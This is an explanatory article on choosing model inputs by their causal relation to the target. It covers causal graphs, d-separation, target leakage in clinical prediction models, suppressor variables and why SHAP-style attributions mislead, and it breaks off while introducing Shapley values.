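# Choosing model inputs by their causal relation to the target: how non-causal features mislead explanations, and when to exclude them

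## Causal graphs and what it means for one input to block another

A predictive model estimates an outcome, called the *target* and written Y, from other variables, called *features* or inputs. Any variable that correlates with the target can serve as an input, whether it causes the target, results from it, or merely shares a cause with it. People who only want the estimate often have little reason to care about the difference, but it matters when they ask why the model gave that estimate, because the answer is easy to mistake for an explanation of what causes the target.

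*Machine learning-based prediction of COVID-19 diagnosis based on symptoms* (Zoabi, Deri-Rozov and Shomron, 2021) describes a model trained on 51,831 people whom Israel tested for the virus in late March 2020 and evaluated on 47,401 people from the following week. Its eight yes/no inputs were sex, age 60 or over, known contact with an infected person, and five symptoms. The area under its ROC curve was 0.90, meaning it ranked a random person with a positive test above a random person with a negative test about nine times in ten. To see which inputs mattered, the researchers computed SHAP values, a popular way to divide each prediction into a contribution from every input. They identified fever and cough as key, and close contact with a confirmed case as also important.

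People can catch the virus through contact with an infected person, and the infection can then cause a fever. An input that the target causes, such as fever here, is an *anti-causal feature*. Readers already know that infection causes fever, so a high SHAP value for fever is unlikely to mislead them, but they may not know the causal direction for less familiar inputs. In *Enhancing COVID-19 Screening Models With Epidemiological and Mobility Features*, Choo, Lee and colleagues (2026) built a newer screening model from smartphone data (area under the curve 0.91). Cough again had the largest SHAP value, and how widely a person had travelled the day before the test ranked lower. The team included travel because they hypothesised that moving around raises the risk of infection, but they concede that people with severe early symptoms may also move around less. The SHAP value does not show whether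 travel affects infection or infection affects travel.

Even the symptoms recorded in the Israeli data partly reflected the test result. Of the people with a recorded headache, 96.2 percent had tested positive, which Zoabi and colleagues attribute to more complete symptom reporting for people who tested positive. Without the three symptoms affected by this reporting bias, the model's area under the curve fell to 0.862.

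*On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, 2012) introduces the term *anticausal prediction* for inferring a cause from its effects, and describes the practice as ubiquitous in machine learning. For example, when a program reads handwritten digits, the writer's intention to write a 7 produces the image, and the program infers the 7 from the image.

### Structural causal models and interventions

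Keeping these relations straight takes a notation for which variable acts on which. A *structural causal model* supplies one equation per variable. In the definition that Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, use, each variable V gets its value from a function

V = f(parents of V, noise of V),

where the noise stands for everything outside the model that affects V, and the noise terms are independent of one another. The equation is an assignment. The right side determines the left, and rearranging it as one would in algebra destroys its meaning.

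Here is a small invented model of a lung disease. A is the amount of smoke a person breathes at work, X is lung damage, and Y, the target, is the severity of the resulting disease. W is the pollen level, and S is a cough score that a clinic records.

X = A + noise
Y = X + noise
S = Y + W + noise

A, W and the three noise terms are all independent, with variance 1 and, for convenience, mean 0. (Independent variances add up, so X has variance 2, Y has 3 and S has 5.) To get the *causal graph*, draw an arrow to each variable from every variable in its equation:

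A → X → Y → S ← W

The arrows may not form a cycle. X is the *parent*, or direct cause, of Y, and S is Y's only *child*, or direct effect. A variable's *ancestors* are its direct and indirect causes, and its *descendants* are its direct and indirect effects. A and X are ancestors of Y, and S is its only descendant. W is neither an ancestor nor a descendant of Y, but they share the child S.

Whether one variable is a parent of another depends on which variables are in the graph. If nobody had measured lung damage (X), the graph would be A → Y → S ← W, and smoke exposure (A) would be a direct cause of Y. Similarly, adding a stage of inflammation between X and Y would make X an indirect cause. Assuming that the noise terms are independent is a stronger assumption than it looks, because it rules out any unmeasured common cause of two variables, and real data often have such causes.

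The equations make the difference between intervening and observing exact. An *intervention*, written do(X = x), replaces the equation for X with the constant x and leaves the other equations alone; in the graph, it deletes every arrow into X. An observation leaves all the equations unchanged and selects the cases where X happened to equal x. Chen and Bhatia (2024), in *Modeling and Discovering Direct Causes for Predictive Models*, contrast instructing a patient to take a drug with seeing that a patient takes it. Schölkopf and colleagues give the example of storks, whose number correlates with the human birth rate and may well help to predict it, but this gives no reason to think that breeding storks would raise the birth rate.

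In the lung model, setting X to 1 gives an average severity of 1, and so does setting A to 1, because the smoke acts through the lungs. Setting the cough score S to 5 leaves average severity at 0, because S does not appear in the equation for Y or for any ancestor of Y. But patients in whom the clinic *observes* a score of 5 are, on average, much sicker than the rest.

### Chains, forks and colliders

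A path between two variables is a sequence of arrows that joins them, whichever way the arrows point. Whether a path carries an association depends on how the arrows meet at the variables along it. Two arrows can meet in only three ways, which *A Survey on Causal Discovery Methods for I.I.D. and Time Series Data* (2023) calls the building blocks of causal graphs.

In a *chain*, one variable acts on a second, which acts on a third. For example, rain makes a road wet, and a wet road lengthens a car's braking distance, so rain and braking distance are correlated. But if rain affects braking only by wetting the road, someone who has measured the water on the surface learns nothing more about braking distance from hearing that it rained.

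A *fork* is a common cause with two effects. *Causality-based Feature Selection* (Yu, Guo and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of smokers' yellow fingers, which predict lung cancer well but do not explain it. Smoking causes both the stains and the cancer. In this simple picture, the stains do not help predict cancer among people who smoke the same amount.

The *collider* behaves the other way round. Two arrows point into the same variable, and its two causes are unrelated until somebody learns the value of their common effect. Martin and Haufe have a patient who ignores the doctor's request to skip breakfast before a blood glucose test. Their equation for the reading G is

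G = 85 + 0.4·C + 40·D + noise,

where C is the carbohydrate in the breakfast in grams (average 60, standard deviation 25), D is 1 if the patient has diabetes and 0 if not (15 percent do), and the noise has a standard deviation of 10. Breakfast and diabetes are independent. Now suppose that the reading is 129. For a patient who ate 110 grams, breakfast accounts for all of it, since 85 + 44 = 129, and the probability of diabetes drops to less than one in ten thousand. For a patient who ate 10 grams, breakfast accounts for only 89, the missing 40 is exactly what diabetes would add, and the probability is 99.8 percent. So among patients with the same reading, a bigger breakfast goes with less diabetes, though no breakfast ever protected anybody from it. *d-Separation Without Tears* (2000), an introduction on a UCLA blog about causal analysis, uses the usual name for this, "explaining away".

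### The rule for a blocked path

These three patterns combine into one rule for paths of any length. Let Z be the set of variables whose values are known. Z *blocks* a path if at least one of two things is true:

- the path contains a chain or a fork whose middle variable is in Z;
- the path contains a collider, and neither the collider nor any of its descendants is in Z.

A path is blocked if it is blocked at any point along it. If Z blocks every path between two variables, Z *d-separates* them (the d is for "directional"). An input counts as blocked when the other known variables block all of its paths to the target.

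The second condition mentions descendants because knowing an effect of a variable can connect its causes, just as knowing the variable itself can. Suppose the clinic in the lung model had lost its cough scores but kept a record of who received cough syrup. That record would be an effect of S, so knowing it would connect pollen and disease severity as knowing S does, but more weakly.

Geiger, Verma and Pearl (2013), in *d-Separation*, state a 1988 theorem that whenever two sets of variables are d-separated, they are independent in every probability distribution that fits the graph. No rule based only on the graph can identify more independences, because any that d-separation misses fails in at least one of those distributions. One can therefore tell from the graph, before seeing any data, that some input will be useless once certain others are in the model.

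The reverse inference, from independence in the data to separation in the graph, requires *faithfulness*, the assumption that associations along different paths don't cancel exactly. Suppose that exercise lowered weight by burning energy and raised it by exactly as much by increasing appetite. Exercise and weight would then show no association, although two open paths connect them.

Applied to the lung model, the rule gives the following.

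| Input | Role | Path to Y | Nothing else known | Given X | Given S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, smoke exposure | indirect cause | A → X → Y | open | blocked at X | open |
| X, lung damage | direct cause | X → Y | open | (known) | open |
| S, cough score | effect, anti-causal | S ← Y | open | open | (known) |
| W, pollen | other cause of S | W → S ← Y | blocked at S | blocked at S | open |

Knowing the lung damage makes smoke exposure (A) redundant, but knowing the cough score (S) does not, because S is not on the path from A to Y. Pollen (W) is useless for predicting severity on its own but becomes useful once the cough score is available, since a high score on a day with little pollen points to disease, while a high score at the peak of the season may not. Martin and Haufe call an input like W a *suppressor*. It is connected to the target through a collider, and a model can use it to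 remove noise from another input, here the part of the cough that pollen produced.

An input is blocked when it adds no information about the target beyond what the other known inputs provide, but it can still be a cause of the target. Smoke exposure is blocked given lung damage, yet reducing it would still make people less ill. Pollen is open given the cough score, although it has no influence on the disease. Whether an input is blocked also depends on which other inputs are available, so smoke exposure is redundant for a clinic that scans lungs but valuable for one that does not.

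### The Markov boundary

Suppose the clinic wants the shortest list of inputs that still permits the best possible prediction. A *Markov blanket* of the target is any set of variables that, once known, makes the target independent of all the others. The set of all variables other than the target is always a blanket. A *Markov boundary* is a blanket that contains no smaller blanket. Yu and colleagues cite the standard result that, under faithfulness, the target has exactly one Markov boundary, which consists of its parents, its children and its children's other parents. In their example, the boundary of lung cancer contains smoking and genetics (parents), coughing and fatigue (children), and allergy (a child's other parent).

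Allergy is on the list even though it neither causes lung cancer nor results from it, and the two are independent in the population as a whole. It belongs there because coughing is also on the list, and allergy makes people cough. A model that has coughing among its inputs has conditioned on a collider, which opens the path from allergy to cancer, so the model predicts better if it can distinguish an allergic cough from the other kind. *Dynamic Feature Acquisition with Arbitrary Conditional Flows* (2020) gives a short proof of the general case. If all the other variables are known, the shared child is among them, so the child's other parent always adds information about the target. If a variable is not a parent, child or co-parent of the target, the known variables block every path between it and the target.

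In the lung model the boundary is X, S and W. It leaves out one of the two causes of the disease and includes two variables that are not causes, because membership depends on predictive use and on nothing else. (The *stable blanket* is a trimmed version, for settings in which somebody may intervene on the target's effects.)

### Explaining the model and explaining the world

A model is also a mechanism whose inputs act on its output. Chen and Bhatia apply this idea to a model that predicts a disease from a patient's age, symptom and medication. In a causal graph of the patient, the disease causes the symptom, so changing the symptom does not change the disease. In a causal graph of the prediction, arrows run from age, symptom and medication to the model's output. Using the patient's graph to reason about the model would lead to the wrong conclusion that editing the symptom field leaves the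 prediction unchanged.

Ŷ denotes the model's prediction and Y the actual severity. A patient who takes cough syrup intervenes on the cough score S. The score falls and a model that uses S lowers Ŷ, but the patient is just as ill as before. So an input that does not cause the target still causes the prediction if the model uses it. Good training does not prevent this. If a model learned the true distribution of severity given all four inputs, the direct causes of its output would be exactly the inputs in the Markov boundary, which include cough score and pollen. A linear regression on the four inputs would also put weight on both.

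"Why did the model predict this?" and "what would change the outcome?" are therefore separate questions, and Flaxman, Carr and colleagues (2026), in *FADO*, measure how far the answers diverge. For the second question they define the effect of an input as the difference in the average target between setting the input to +1 and setting it to −1:

Δ = E[Y | do(input = +1)] − E[Y | do(input = −1)].

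In the original units of the lung model, Δ is 2 for both smoke exposure and lung damage, and 0 for the cough score and for pollen. Flaxman and colleagues compared effects of this kind with SHAP values in five small graphs. An effect of the target and a collider both received high SHAP values, although manipulating them would not change the target. Conversely, a cause that acted entirely through another input received a low SHAP value, although manipulating it would have a large effect on the target. Smoke exposure is such a cause whenever lung damage is also an input.

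This is not a flaw in SHAP, which is meant to explain predictions. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) compares two competing versions of the SHAP calculation. One spreads importance over correlated inputs, including some that the model may never use. The other gives importance only to inputs that the model does use, and the paper recommends it when the aim is to explain the model itself. The paper's test with loan data measured which version better helped hypothetical applicants lower their risk of default *according to the model*. That is the right test for explaining a model, but an applicant can lower the predicted risk without becoming more likely to repay.

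The choice of version also affects what an attribution score can show. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists claims from published applied papers that no standard attribution method supports without strong extra assumptions. One is that a feature "caused the prediction". Inputs do cause predictions (compare Chen and Bhatia), but when the calculation credits inputs that the model ignores, a high score does not show that the input affected the output, let alone the target. Another claim on the list, that one feature matters more than another "for the underlying phenomenon", is unsupported under either version.

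Changing an input by hand and watching the model's output does not by itself establish that the input causes the outcome. *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation* (Cheng, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes the resulting difference as inherently an association, which indicates a direct cause of the outcome only under further conditions. The experiment does intervene on the inputs to the model's prediction, Ŷ, but the model learned how to respond to those inputs from correlations in the training data.

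Researchers often confuse the two questions. In *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, Wang, Ragodos and colleagues (2024) reviewed 181 business studies that made substantive use of SHAP or LIME, a similar tool, and found that about 42.5 percent treated the explanations as evidence about the data behind the model. One study they cite interpreted SHAP values as showing what drives hotel guests' satisfaction, and based advice to managers on them. That advice is sound only if the inputs with high values cause satisfaction, which the SHAP values could not establish.

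Restricting a model to true causes removes the cough score and the pollen from the explanation, but changing an input to the model can still have a different effect from changing that variable in the real world. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) notes that a real-world intervention on one variable may change other inputs as well. Suppose a model predicts severity from only smoke exposure and lung damage. If we lower the smoke value in the data file and keep lung damage the same, a well-trained model's prediction hardly changes. Reducing the smoke in the workshop, however, also changes the lungs over time.

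## Sorting candidate inputs into causes, effects and neither

People do better to judge whether an input is a cause of the target, an effect of it or neither before they train a model. A trained model's importance scores do not show causal direction, and anyone who has seen that an input predicts well can usually think of a reason why it should be a cause. The following five questions, asked in order, are enough to classify most inputs.

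1. When did someone record the value, relative to the target?
2. If somebody changed the input, would the target change?
3. If somebody changed the target, would the input change?
4. Does something else affect both?
5. Does the input stand in for something that nobody measured?

Timing comes first because it alone can rule out an input. A model cannot use a value that does not exist yet when it has to predict, whatever the value's causal role. But a value may be recorded long after the event it describes, as when a survey asks a sixty-year-old woman how long she went to school. The recording date determines whether the value is available to the model, but the date of the event helps determine whether the input influences the target or the target influences the input.

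The two questions about changing things are the same as the interventions in the lung model, which show that lung damage is a cause and the cough score is an effect. For smokers' yellow fingers and lung cancer, the answer to both questions is no, and the two are correlated because smoking causes both. The question about shared causes is useful even when one of the other answers is yes, because an input can affect the target and also share a cause with it, in which case only part of their correlation is causal.

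Some inputs are stand-ins for something else. *Data Leakage in Health Outcomes Prediction With Machine Learning* (Chiavegatto Filho, Batista and dos Santos, 2021) gives the textbook example of a patient's ID number. The number doesn't affect anybody's health, but patients of the same hospital often have similar numbers, so a model can learn to associate a cancer hospital's numbers with cancer. Once we know what an input stands for, we can ask the earlier questions about that instead. The ID number stands for the hospital, and it behaves like an effect because cancer brings people to the cancer hospital.

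In the lung model, the answer to every question about influence, shared causes and stand-ins is no for pollen. But pollen is useful alongside the cough score, so its entry should mention that score.

### Four labels and a diabetes survey

Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, had to sort the inputs of 16 prediction tasks in order to compare models trained on different groups of them. They consulted published research, government institutions and a medical practitioner, and used these labels:

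- *Causal*: the feature almost certainly affects the target, and influence in the other direction is hard to argue.
- *Arguably causal*: all the causal features, plus those that affect the target but may also respond to it, plus those whose effect on the target is plausible but not certain.
- *Anti-causal*: the target almost certainly affects the feature, and influence in the other direction is hard to argue.
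- *Other*: everything else.

Nastl and Hardt deliberately keep the causal list strict and accept that it may miss real causes. The arguably causal list includes everything on the causal list, and it may also include features that aren't causes, because they want it to cover every direct cause of the target in the data.

Their diabetes task has 25 inputs from a US health survey. The target is whether a respondent has a diagnosis of diabetes.

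| Label | Inputs | What they are |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | 4 | education, having ever smoked 100 cigarettes, sex, marital status |
| Arguably causal (besides those 4) | 13 | body mass index (two versions), fruit, vegetables, current smoking, alcohol (two), exercise, income, physical health, mental health, time since last check-up, going without a doctor because of cost |
| Anti-causal | 6 | high blood pressure, high cholesterol, time since last cholesterol check, stroke, heart disease, health insurance |
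| Other | 2 | state, year of the survey |

Education and past smoking are established risk factors, and a diagnosis in middle age can hardly change how long somebody went to school. Education presumably affects diabetes through income, diet, weight and similar factors, which are also in the data, so it may be only an indirect cause. The scheme does not separate direct from indirect causes.

Obesity raises the risk of diabetes, but insulin therapy can also make people gain weight. A poor diet also raises the risk, but a diagnosis may lead people to eat better. Nastl and Hardt therefore call both obesity and diet arguably causal. The two smoking questions get different labels for the same reason. A diagnosis may persuade someone to quit, which changes the answer to "do you smoke now?" but not the answer to "have you ever smoked 100 cigarettes?"

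High blood pressure is anti-causal because diabetes increases the risk of it. Insurance is also labeled anti-causal, on the argument that the cost of treatment encourages people with diabetes to get covered. The insurance label is easier to dispute. The target is a *diagnosis*, and people without insurance may go undiagnosed because they see a doctor less often. Nastl and Hardt themselves count health care use as arguably causal, and insurance affects that use.

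An input's label depends on the target. Nastl and Hardt list diabetes as a cause of high blood pressure, so high blood pressure is an effect when diabetes is the target. State of residence is "other" for diabetes but causal for whether a household receives food stamps.

The meaning of "causal" varies across the wider literature, so it is worth checking in each paper. *Causal Feature Selection for Responsible Machine Learning* (Moraffah, Sheth and colleagues, 2024) uses "causal features" for the target's whole Markov blanket, which includes its effects. High blood pressure could therefore be a causal feature of diabetes in that paper's sense and an anti-causal one in Nastl and Hardt's.

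### Target leakage

An input leaks the target if it records the outcome or what people did in response to it. *Label leakage unmasked*, a 2026 audit of autism-screening models, uses a wider definition that covers anything derived from the target or causally downstream of it. Some of the models it describes receive the answers to a questionnaire and predict a label that a fixed rule computes from those same answers.

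The wider definition of leakage counts every anti-causal feature as a leak, including fever in a COVID-19 model. But fever that a nurse has already measured can still help a clinic make a diagnosis, unlike an entry that is only written afterward.

Coders finalise hospital billing codes only after the patient has left, so the codes can reflect the outcome a model is meant to predict. In *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained models to predict death in hospital from these codes alone. They used 422,534 admissions, 2.0 percent of which ended in death. A logistic regression reached an area under the curve of 0.976, better than published models that also used much of the rest of the health record. Cardiac arrest, brain death and an encounter for palliative care were among the codes that raised the predicted odds most. Brain death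 is nearly the same as the outcome, and doctors often offer palliative care when they expect a patient to die.

Another model by Ramadan and colleagues relied on a more surprising code, for superficial injury to the cornea. They suggest that a clinician who bothers to document a scratched eye probably has a stable patient, so the code would be a proxy for the absence of more serious problems.

The practice is common. Ramadan and colleagues reviewed 100 prediction studies that used two versions of one public hospital database, starting with the most cited. Of these, 92 predicted an outcome within a single admission, and 37 of the 92 (40.2 percent) used that admission's codes as inputs, despite warnings against this in the documentation of both versions.

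Treatment orders are harder to spot because they often precede the official outcome. The Epic Sepsis Model, which many US hospitals use, repeatedly scores each patient's risk of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024), Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues tested the model on 77,582 hospital stays and varied which predictions they counted.

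| Predictions counted | Area under the curve |
|---|---|
| all, up to discharge | 0.87 |
| those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 |
| those before staff ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test | 0.47 |

A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, so the model could not tell who would develop sepsis before the staff had acted on a suspicion of it. In 84.8 percent of the sepsis cases, such an order came before the patient met the criteria, so a rule that only checks whether an input is dated before onset would have admitted the orders. The model also has less data about the patient early in a stay, which may explain part of the drop.

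In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) suggest that the original model may have performed poorly partly because it used antibiotics as predictors. They tested its successor on 227,091 encounters in four health systems. Its area under the curve ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90, when they counted only predictions made before the first antibiotic order. The developer had also changed the type of model and let each site tune it, so the improvement cannot be attributed to antibiotics alone. More than 100 organisations still used the original model in August 2025.

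That study's definition of sepsis requires a body fluid culture and at least two doses of antibiotics, so an antibiotic order is both a response to the suspected disease and part of the label. *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction*, a 2026 review, finds a similar problem in kidney disease, where many models take as inputs the laboratory values that help define the disease. Such a model can automate the classification of patients, but a high score is not evidence that it can predict the disease early.

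A score of 0.976 is suspiciously high, but smaller leaks produce scores that look like ordinary success. Chiavegatto Filho and colleagues criticise a model meant to predict who would develop high blood pressure within a year, which had an area under the curve of 0.870. Five of its six most important inputs were drugs for high blood pressure, so it may have been finding people who already had the condition but no diagnosis on file. In their own data on COVID-19 patients, they removed mechanical ventilation from a model that predicted admission to intensive care, because ventilation usually starts after admission. The area under the curve fell from 0.76 to 0.64. They argue that no statistical method can detect leakage and that researchers need an account of how each input affects the outcome over time.

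Researchers can create a leak when they assemble the data. *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites* (2024) describes a common case in which they follow patients with sepsis from admission to onset and all other patients from admission to discharge. Time since admission then helps predict the label, as do events typical of the last days of a stay, such as weaning from a ventilator.

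This problem also occurs outside medicine. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, found reports of leakage in 17 fields, affecting 294 papers. By May 2024, the running list on Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields. These counts include only errors that someone looked for. They also cover every kind of leakage, including test data used in training, so they do not show how often the leakage came from using an effect of the target as an input.

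### Inputs that resist a single label

Weight and diabetes influence each other, but a causal graph may not contain a cycle. The way out is to give each date its own variable:

weight before → diabetes → weight after

Weight before a diabetes diagnosis also affects weight after it. The survey records only current weight, which for respondents with a diagnosis is the later weight. This is an effect of diabetes and also a proxy for the earlier weight that may have helped cause it. If a dataset includes weight from before the diagnosis, the model builder can use that and call it a cause. Otherwise, "arguably causal" is the more accurate label for weight.

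Other columns contain both causes and effects. The billing codes for one admission may include both diabetes, which the patient has had for years and which may well contribute to a death, and brain death. Ramadan and colleagues suggest using only codes from earlier admissions, after checking that nobody edited them later in a payment dispute. Splitting the column by its apparent dates is less safe. US hospital codes carry a flag for conditions "present on admission", but coders assign the flag after assigning the codes. *Challenges and Recommendations for Electronic Health Records Data Extraction and Preparation*, a 2025 guide, warns that the codes have no timestamps and are usually created after discharge. Ramadan and colleagues suggest using the time when the record system stored each value.

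Sex and age raise a different difficulty, because the idea of somebody changing them has no clear meaning. Nastl and Hardt note an active debate about whether traits that nobody can manipulate are proper causes, and they count them as causes. This is reasonable for sorting inputs. Diabetes does not change anyone's sex, so there is no risk of mistaking an effect for a cause. It helps to write down how the trait acts on the target, because people may be able to change something along that route. Nastl and Hardt give the example of pregnancy, which can reveal metabolic problems that a woman already had.

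Causal labels can also be wrong or disputed. Nastl and Hardt say that they probably mislabelled some features, and they advise caution in reusing their lists because later research may overturn them. One entry already looks wrong. In a task about an online learning tool, the target is whether a student answers a problem correctly on the first attempt, and the causal list includes the number of attempts the student made on that problem. A student who gets it right the first time doesn't need to try again, so the count looks like a consequence of the outcome. Asking the timing question would have exposed the error, because the count is not final until after the first attempt.

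Nastl and Hardt tested whether a wrong label could have changed their conclusions by removing one feature at a time from the causal list, adding one at a time to the arguably causal list, and repeating the comparison. They also tried 500 random sets of inputs per task. Changing one feature at a time is a good test for an isolated labeling mistake, but a weaker one for a shared misconception, which would mislabel several related inputs at once.

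### Recording a label so that someone can test it

If the file contains only the word "causal", nobody can check the judgement later. A more useful entry also gives the best rival account and the evidence that would decide between them. For four of the diabetes inputs it might look like this:

| Input | Label | Rival account | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ever smoked 100 cigarettes | causal | hardship leads to both smoking and diabetes | siblings who differ in smoking |
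| Body mass index | arguably causal | treatment caused the weight gain | weight before the diagnosis |
| High blood pressure | anti-causal | obesity causes both | whether the two still go together among people of equal weight |
| Health insurance | anti-causal | insured people get tested more | blood tests of uninsured people |

The entry for high blood pressure shows how a causal graph makes a label testable. If obesity were the only link between high blood pressure and diabetes, the graph would imply that the two conditions are independent among people who weigh the same. If they are still associated, obesity as measured doesn't fully explain the link, though another shared cause might explain the rest.

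Tests like this can refute a causal graph but cannot prove it correct. Zapata Gonzalez (2026), in *A Step Towards Inherently Interpretable Causal Machine Learning Models for Decision Support*, concedes that nobody can confirm in practice that a causal graph is exactly correct, but argues for drawing one anyway because developers would otherwise make the same assumptions without writing them down. When experts disagree about an input, the builder can record both labels, along with the experts' names and reasons. The builder can then train one model with the disputed inputs and one without them to see whether they make any difference.

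Timing should be recorded separately. Ramadan and colleagues recommend deciding in advance when the prediction will be made and publishing a short "variable availability statement" that gives the source of each class of inputs and when its values are assumed to become available.

### Language models as a source of labels

Experts take a long time to work through hundreds of inputs, while a language model can give an opinion on all of them in minutes. In *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability*, Kumar, Adl Zarabi and colleagues (2026) measured how good such opinions are. They took six published causal graphs from medicine, ecology, public health and industry. For every ordered pair of variables, they asked 12 models whether the first directly causes the second, with a yes-or-no answer and a confidence score from 0 to 100. Each model answered under five styles of prompt, from bare variable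 names to worked examples with brief reasoning, for a total of about 2.5 million queries.

The models answered yes far too often. The table covers only pairs for which the correct answer, according to the published graph, was no.

| Actual relation in the graph | Wrong "yes" answers | Share of these with confidence of 80 or more |
|---|---|---|
| B directly causes A | 36.0% | 84.6% |
| A causes B, but only through other variables | 40.0% | 80.8% |
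| any other pair without a direct arrow from A to B | 28.2% | 78.4% |

When sorting inputs, mistaking an indirect cause for a direct one is less serious than reversing an arrow, because the input is still classed as a cause. Reversing an arrow turns a symptom into a cause, and models do this in more than a third of such cases, usually with high confidence.

More than four-fifths of the queries behind these percentages come from one graph, for an expert system that reads recordings of muscle activity. The graph has 186 variables with code-like names. The models did better on familiar subjects, though still not well. On a graph about COVID-19, about 41 percent of the arrows that the larger models proposed were in the published version, and they found about 55 percent of the published arrows. On a large medical graph called Hepar2, fewer than one in ten of their proposed arrows were right.

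The published graphs are also open to dispute. Some indirect causes would count as direct if the graph included different variables, so some of the "wrong" answers may be defensible. All 12 models were open-weight (anyone can download them), and the largest had 72 billion parameters. Stronger models may make fewer mistakes.

Asking the question differently did not reliably help. When Kumar and colleagues had four of the models choose between "A causes B", "B causes A" and "no direct link", only one model improved on both summary measures, and its gain on one of them was slight. Agreement between prompts was a better guide than stated confidence, though the difference was not statistically significant across the six graphs. Among the larger models, keeping only the arrows on which at least four of the five prompts agreed removed nearly half of the proposed arrows and raised the share of correct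 ones from 25 to only 33 percent.

A builder might instead have a language model search the literature for evidence about each input. *Benchmarking LLMs for Pairwise Causal Discovery in Biomedical and Multi-Domain Contexts* (Anuyah, Shajee-Mohan and colleagues, 2026) tested the reading skill this requires. It asked 13 open models whether passages of text stated a causal link, and then which phrases named the cause and the effect. The best average score was 49.57 percent for detecting a link and 47.12 percent for extracting the phrases. The model that did best at detection scored 2.46 percent at extraction.

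With error rates like these, a language model's answer can prompt a search for evidence but cannot replace that evidence. Models may be more useful for filling in the column of rival accounts, where an expert can reject a wrong suggestion in a minute and a good one may help the expert notice that cause and effect have been reversed. They help little with timing unless somebody supplies the details, since a variable's name rarely indicates when a particular hospital's computer stored its value.

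## How inputs that are not causes mislead explanations

Suppose the clinic in the lung model ignores the causal labels and fits a linear regression of disease severity on all four inputs. It has unlimited data, so it finds the best possible weights. The model is a one-line equation that anyone can read, but its weights still misrepresent what makes people ill.

### Effects of the target reduce the weight on its causes

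Severity is Y = X + noise, so lung damage X works as a reading of severity with an error of variance 1. The cough score is S = Y + W + noise, so subtracting the pollen level W leaves a second reading of severity, S − W, whose error also has variance 1. The two errors are independent. A model that puts weight k on the second reading and 1 − k on the first has an expected squared error of

(1 − k)² + k²,

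which is smallest at k = 0.5. The best prediction is the plain average of the two readings:

Ŷ = 0.5·X + 0.5·S − 0.5·W + 0·A.

No other linear combination does better, because the error that remains is uncorrelated with all four inputs.

The model's predictions are ideal, but its weights misrepresent how every input affects the disease. One more unit of lung damage raises severity by 1, yet its weight is 0.5. The cough score gets the other half, although it has no effect on severity. Pollen falsely appears protective. Smoke exposure (A) gets zero weight because the model already includes lung damage, even though reducing exposure would help.

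The more precisely the clinic records the cough score, the more weight shifts to it from lung damage. If the noise in S has variance v instead of 1, the best k is 1/(1 + v). With v = 0.1, the cough score gets a weight of 0.91 and lung damage gets only 0.09, even though lung damage affects the disease as much as before.

Accuracy gives no warning of any of this:

| Inputs | Best prediction | Expected squared error |
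|---|---|---|
| X | X | 1 |
| X and W | X | 1 |
| X and S | 0.67·X + 0.33·S | 0.67 |
| X, S and W | 0.5·X + 0.5·S − 0.5·W | 0.5 |

The first model has the correct weight for lung damage but twice the error of the last. Anyone who chooses between them by test error will choose the one with the misleading weights, even with more data.

The false weights mislead anyone who uses them to plan. A treatment that reduced lung damage by one unit would lower severity by 1, but the weight of 0.5 makes it look half as effective as it is.

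### How a collider gives weight to a suppressor

Pollen is a suppressor in the lung model. It gets a weight of −0.5 because the model uses it to subtract pollen's contribution to the cough score, which is a collider. A reader who interprets the negative weight as a causal effect will wrongly conclude that pollen is good for the lungs.

Statisticians have known about such suppressors for a long time. Martin and Haufe's references on them go back to 1941. Their importance for explaining machine learning models became clear later. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, credit a 2014 paper by Haufe and others with showing that even the standard reading of a linear model can be badly wrong for this reason. They then work out how large the error can get. In their example, the first input is the target plus noise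 with standard deviation s₁, the second is pure noise with standard deviation s₂, and the two noises have correlation c. The best linear classifier uses weights in the ratio

w₂ / w₁ = −c · s₁ / s₂.

The second input contains no information about the target on its own, but the formula can still give it a large weight. With variances of 0.8 and 0.5 and a correlation of 0.8, the ratio is −1.01, so the second input gets slightly more weight than the first.

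Replacing the weights with a more elaborate explanation method does not help. The same paper derives the results of several methods for this example. Permutation importance, which shuffles one column and measures how much the predictions get worse, gives the suppressor a positive score whenever the noises are correlated. Partial dependence plots, which show the average prediction as one input varies, also slope for the suppressor. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) lists other popular methods with the same property, including LIME and counterfactual explanations, and notes that the result for Shapley values can depend on which version of the calculation is used.

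A common way to check an explanation is to delete the inputs it ranks highly and see whether the model gets worse. In the lung model, deleting pollen raises the squared error from 0.5 to 0.67, so this check would count pollen as important. Haufe and colleagues point out that the check has the same flaw as the methods it is supposed to test.

Real data rarely come with a known correct explanation, so Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023), in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, built artificial images in which they knew which pixels were related to the class. They trained linear classifiers on the images and applied a range of explanation methods, most of which could not distinguish the related pixels from the suppressors. The paper also describes how this could mislead a clinician. Suppose a blood marker has a different normal level in men and women,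 while the disease is equally common in both. A good model subtracts the normal level for the patient's sex. A clinician who sees that sex influences the model may wrongly infer that it is a risk factor.

### Shapley values and the protective breakfast

SHAP, the tool behind many of the explanations described so far, is based on *Shapley values*, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. Here the players are the inputs, and the payoff is the difference between the prediction for one case and the average prediction. Put the inputs in a random order and reveal their values one at a time. The Shapley value of an input is the average change in the prediction at the moment when its own value comes out, taken over all possible orders. For an input X_j among n inputs,

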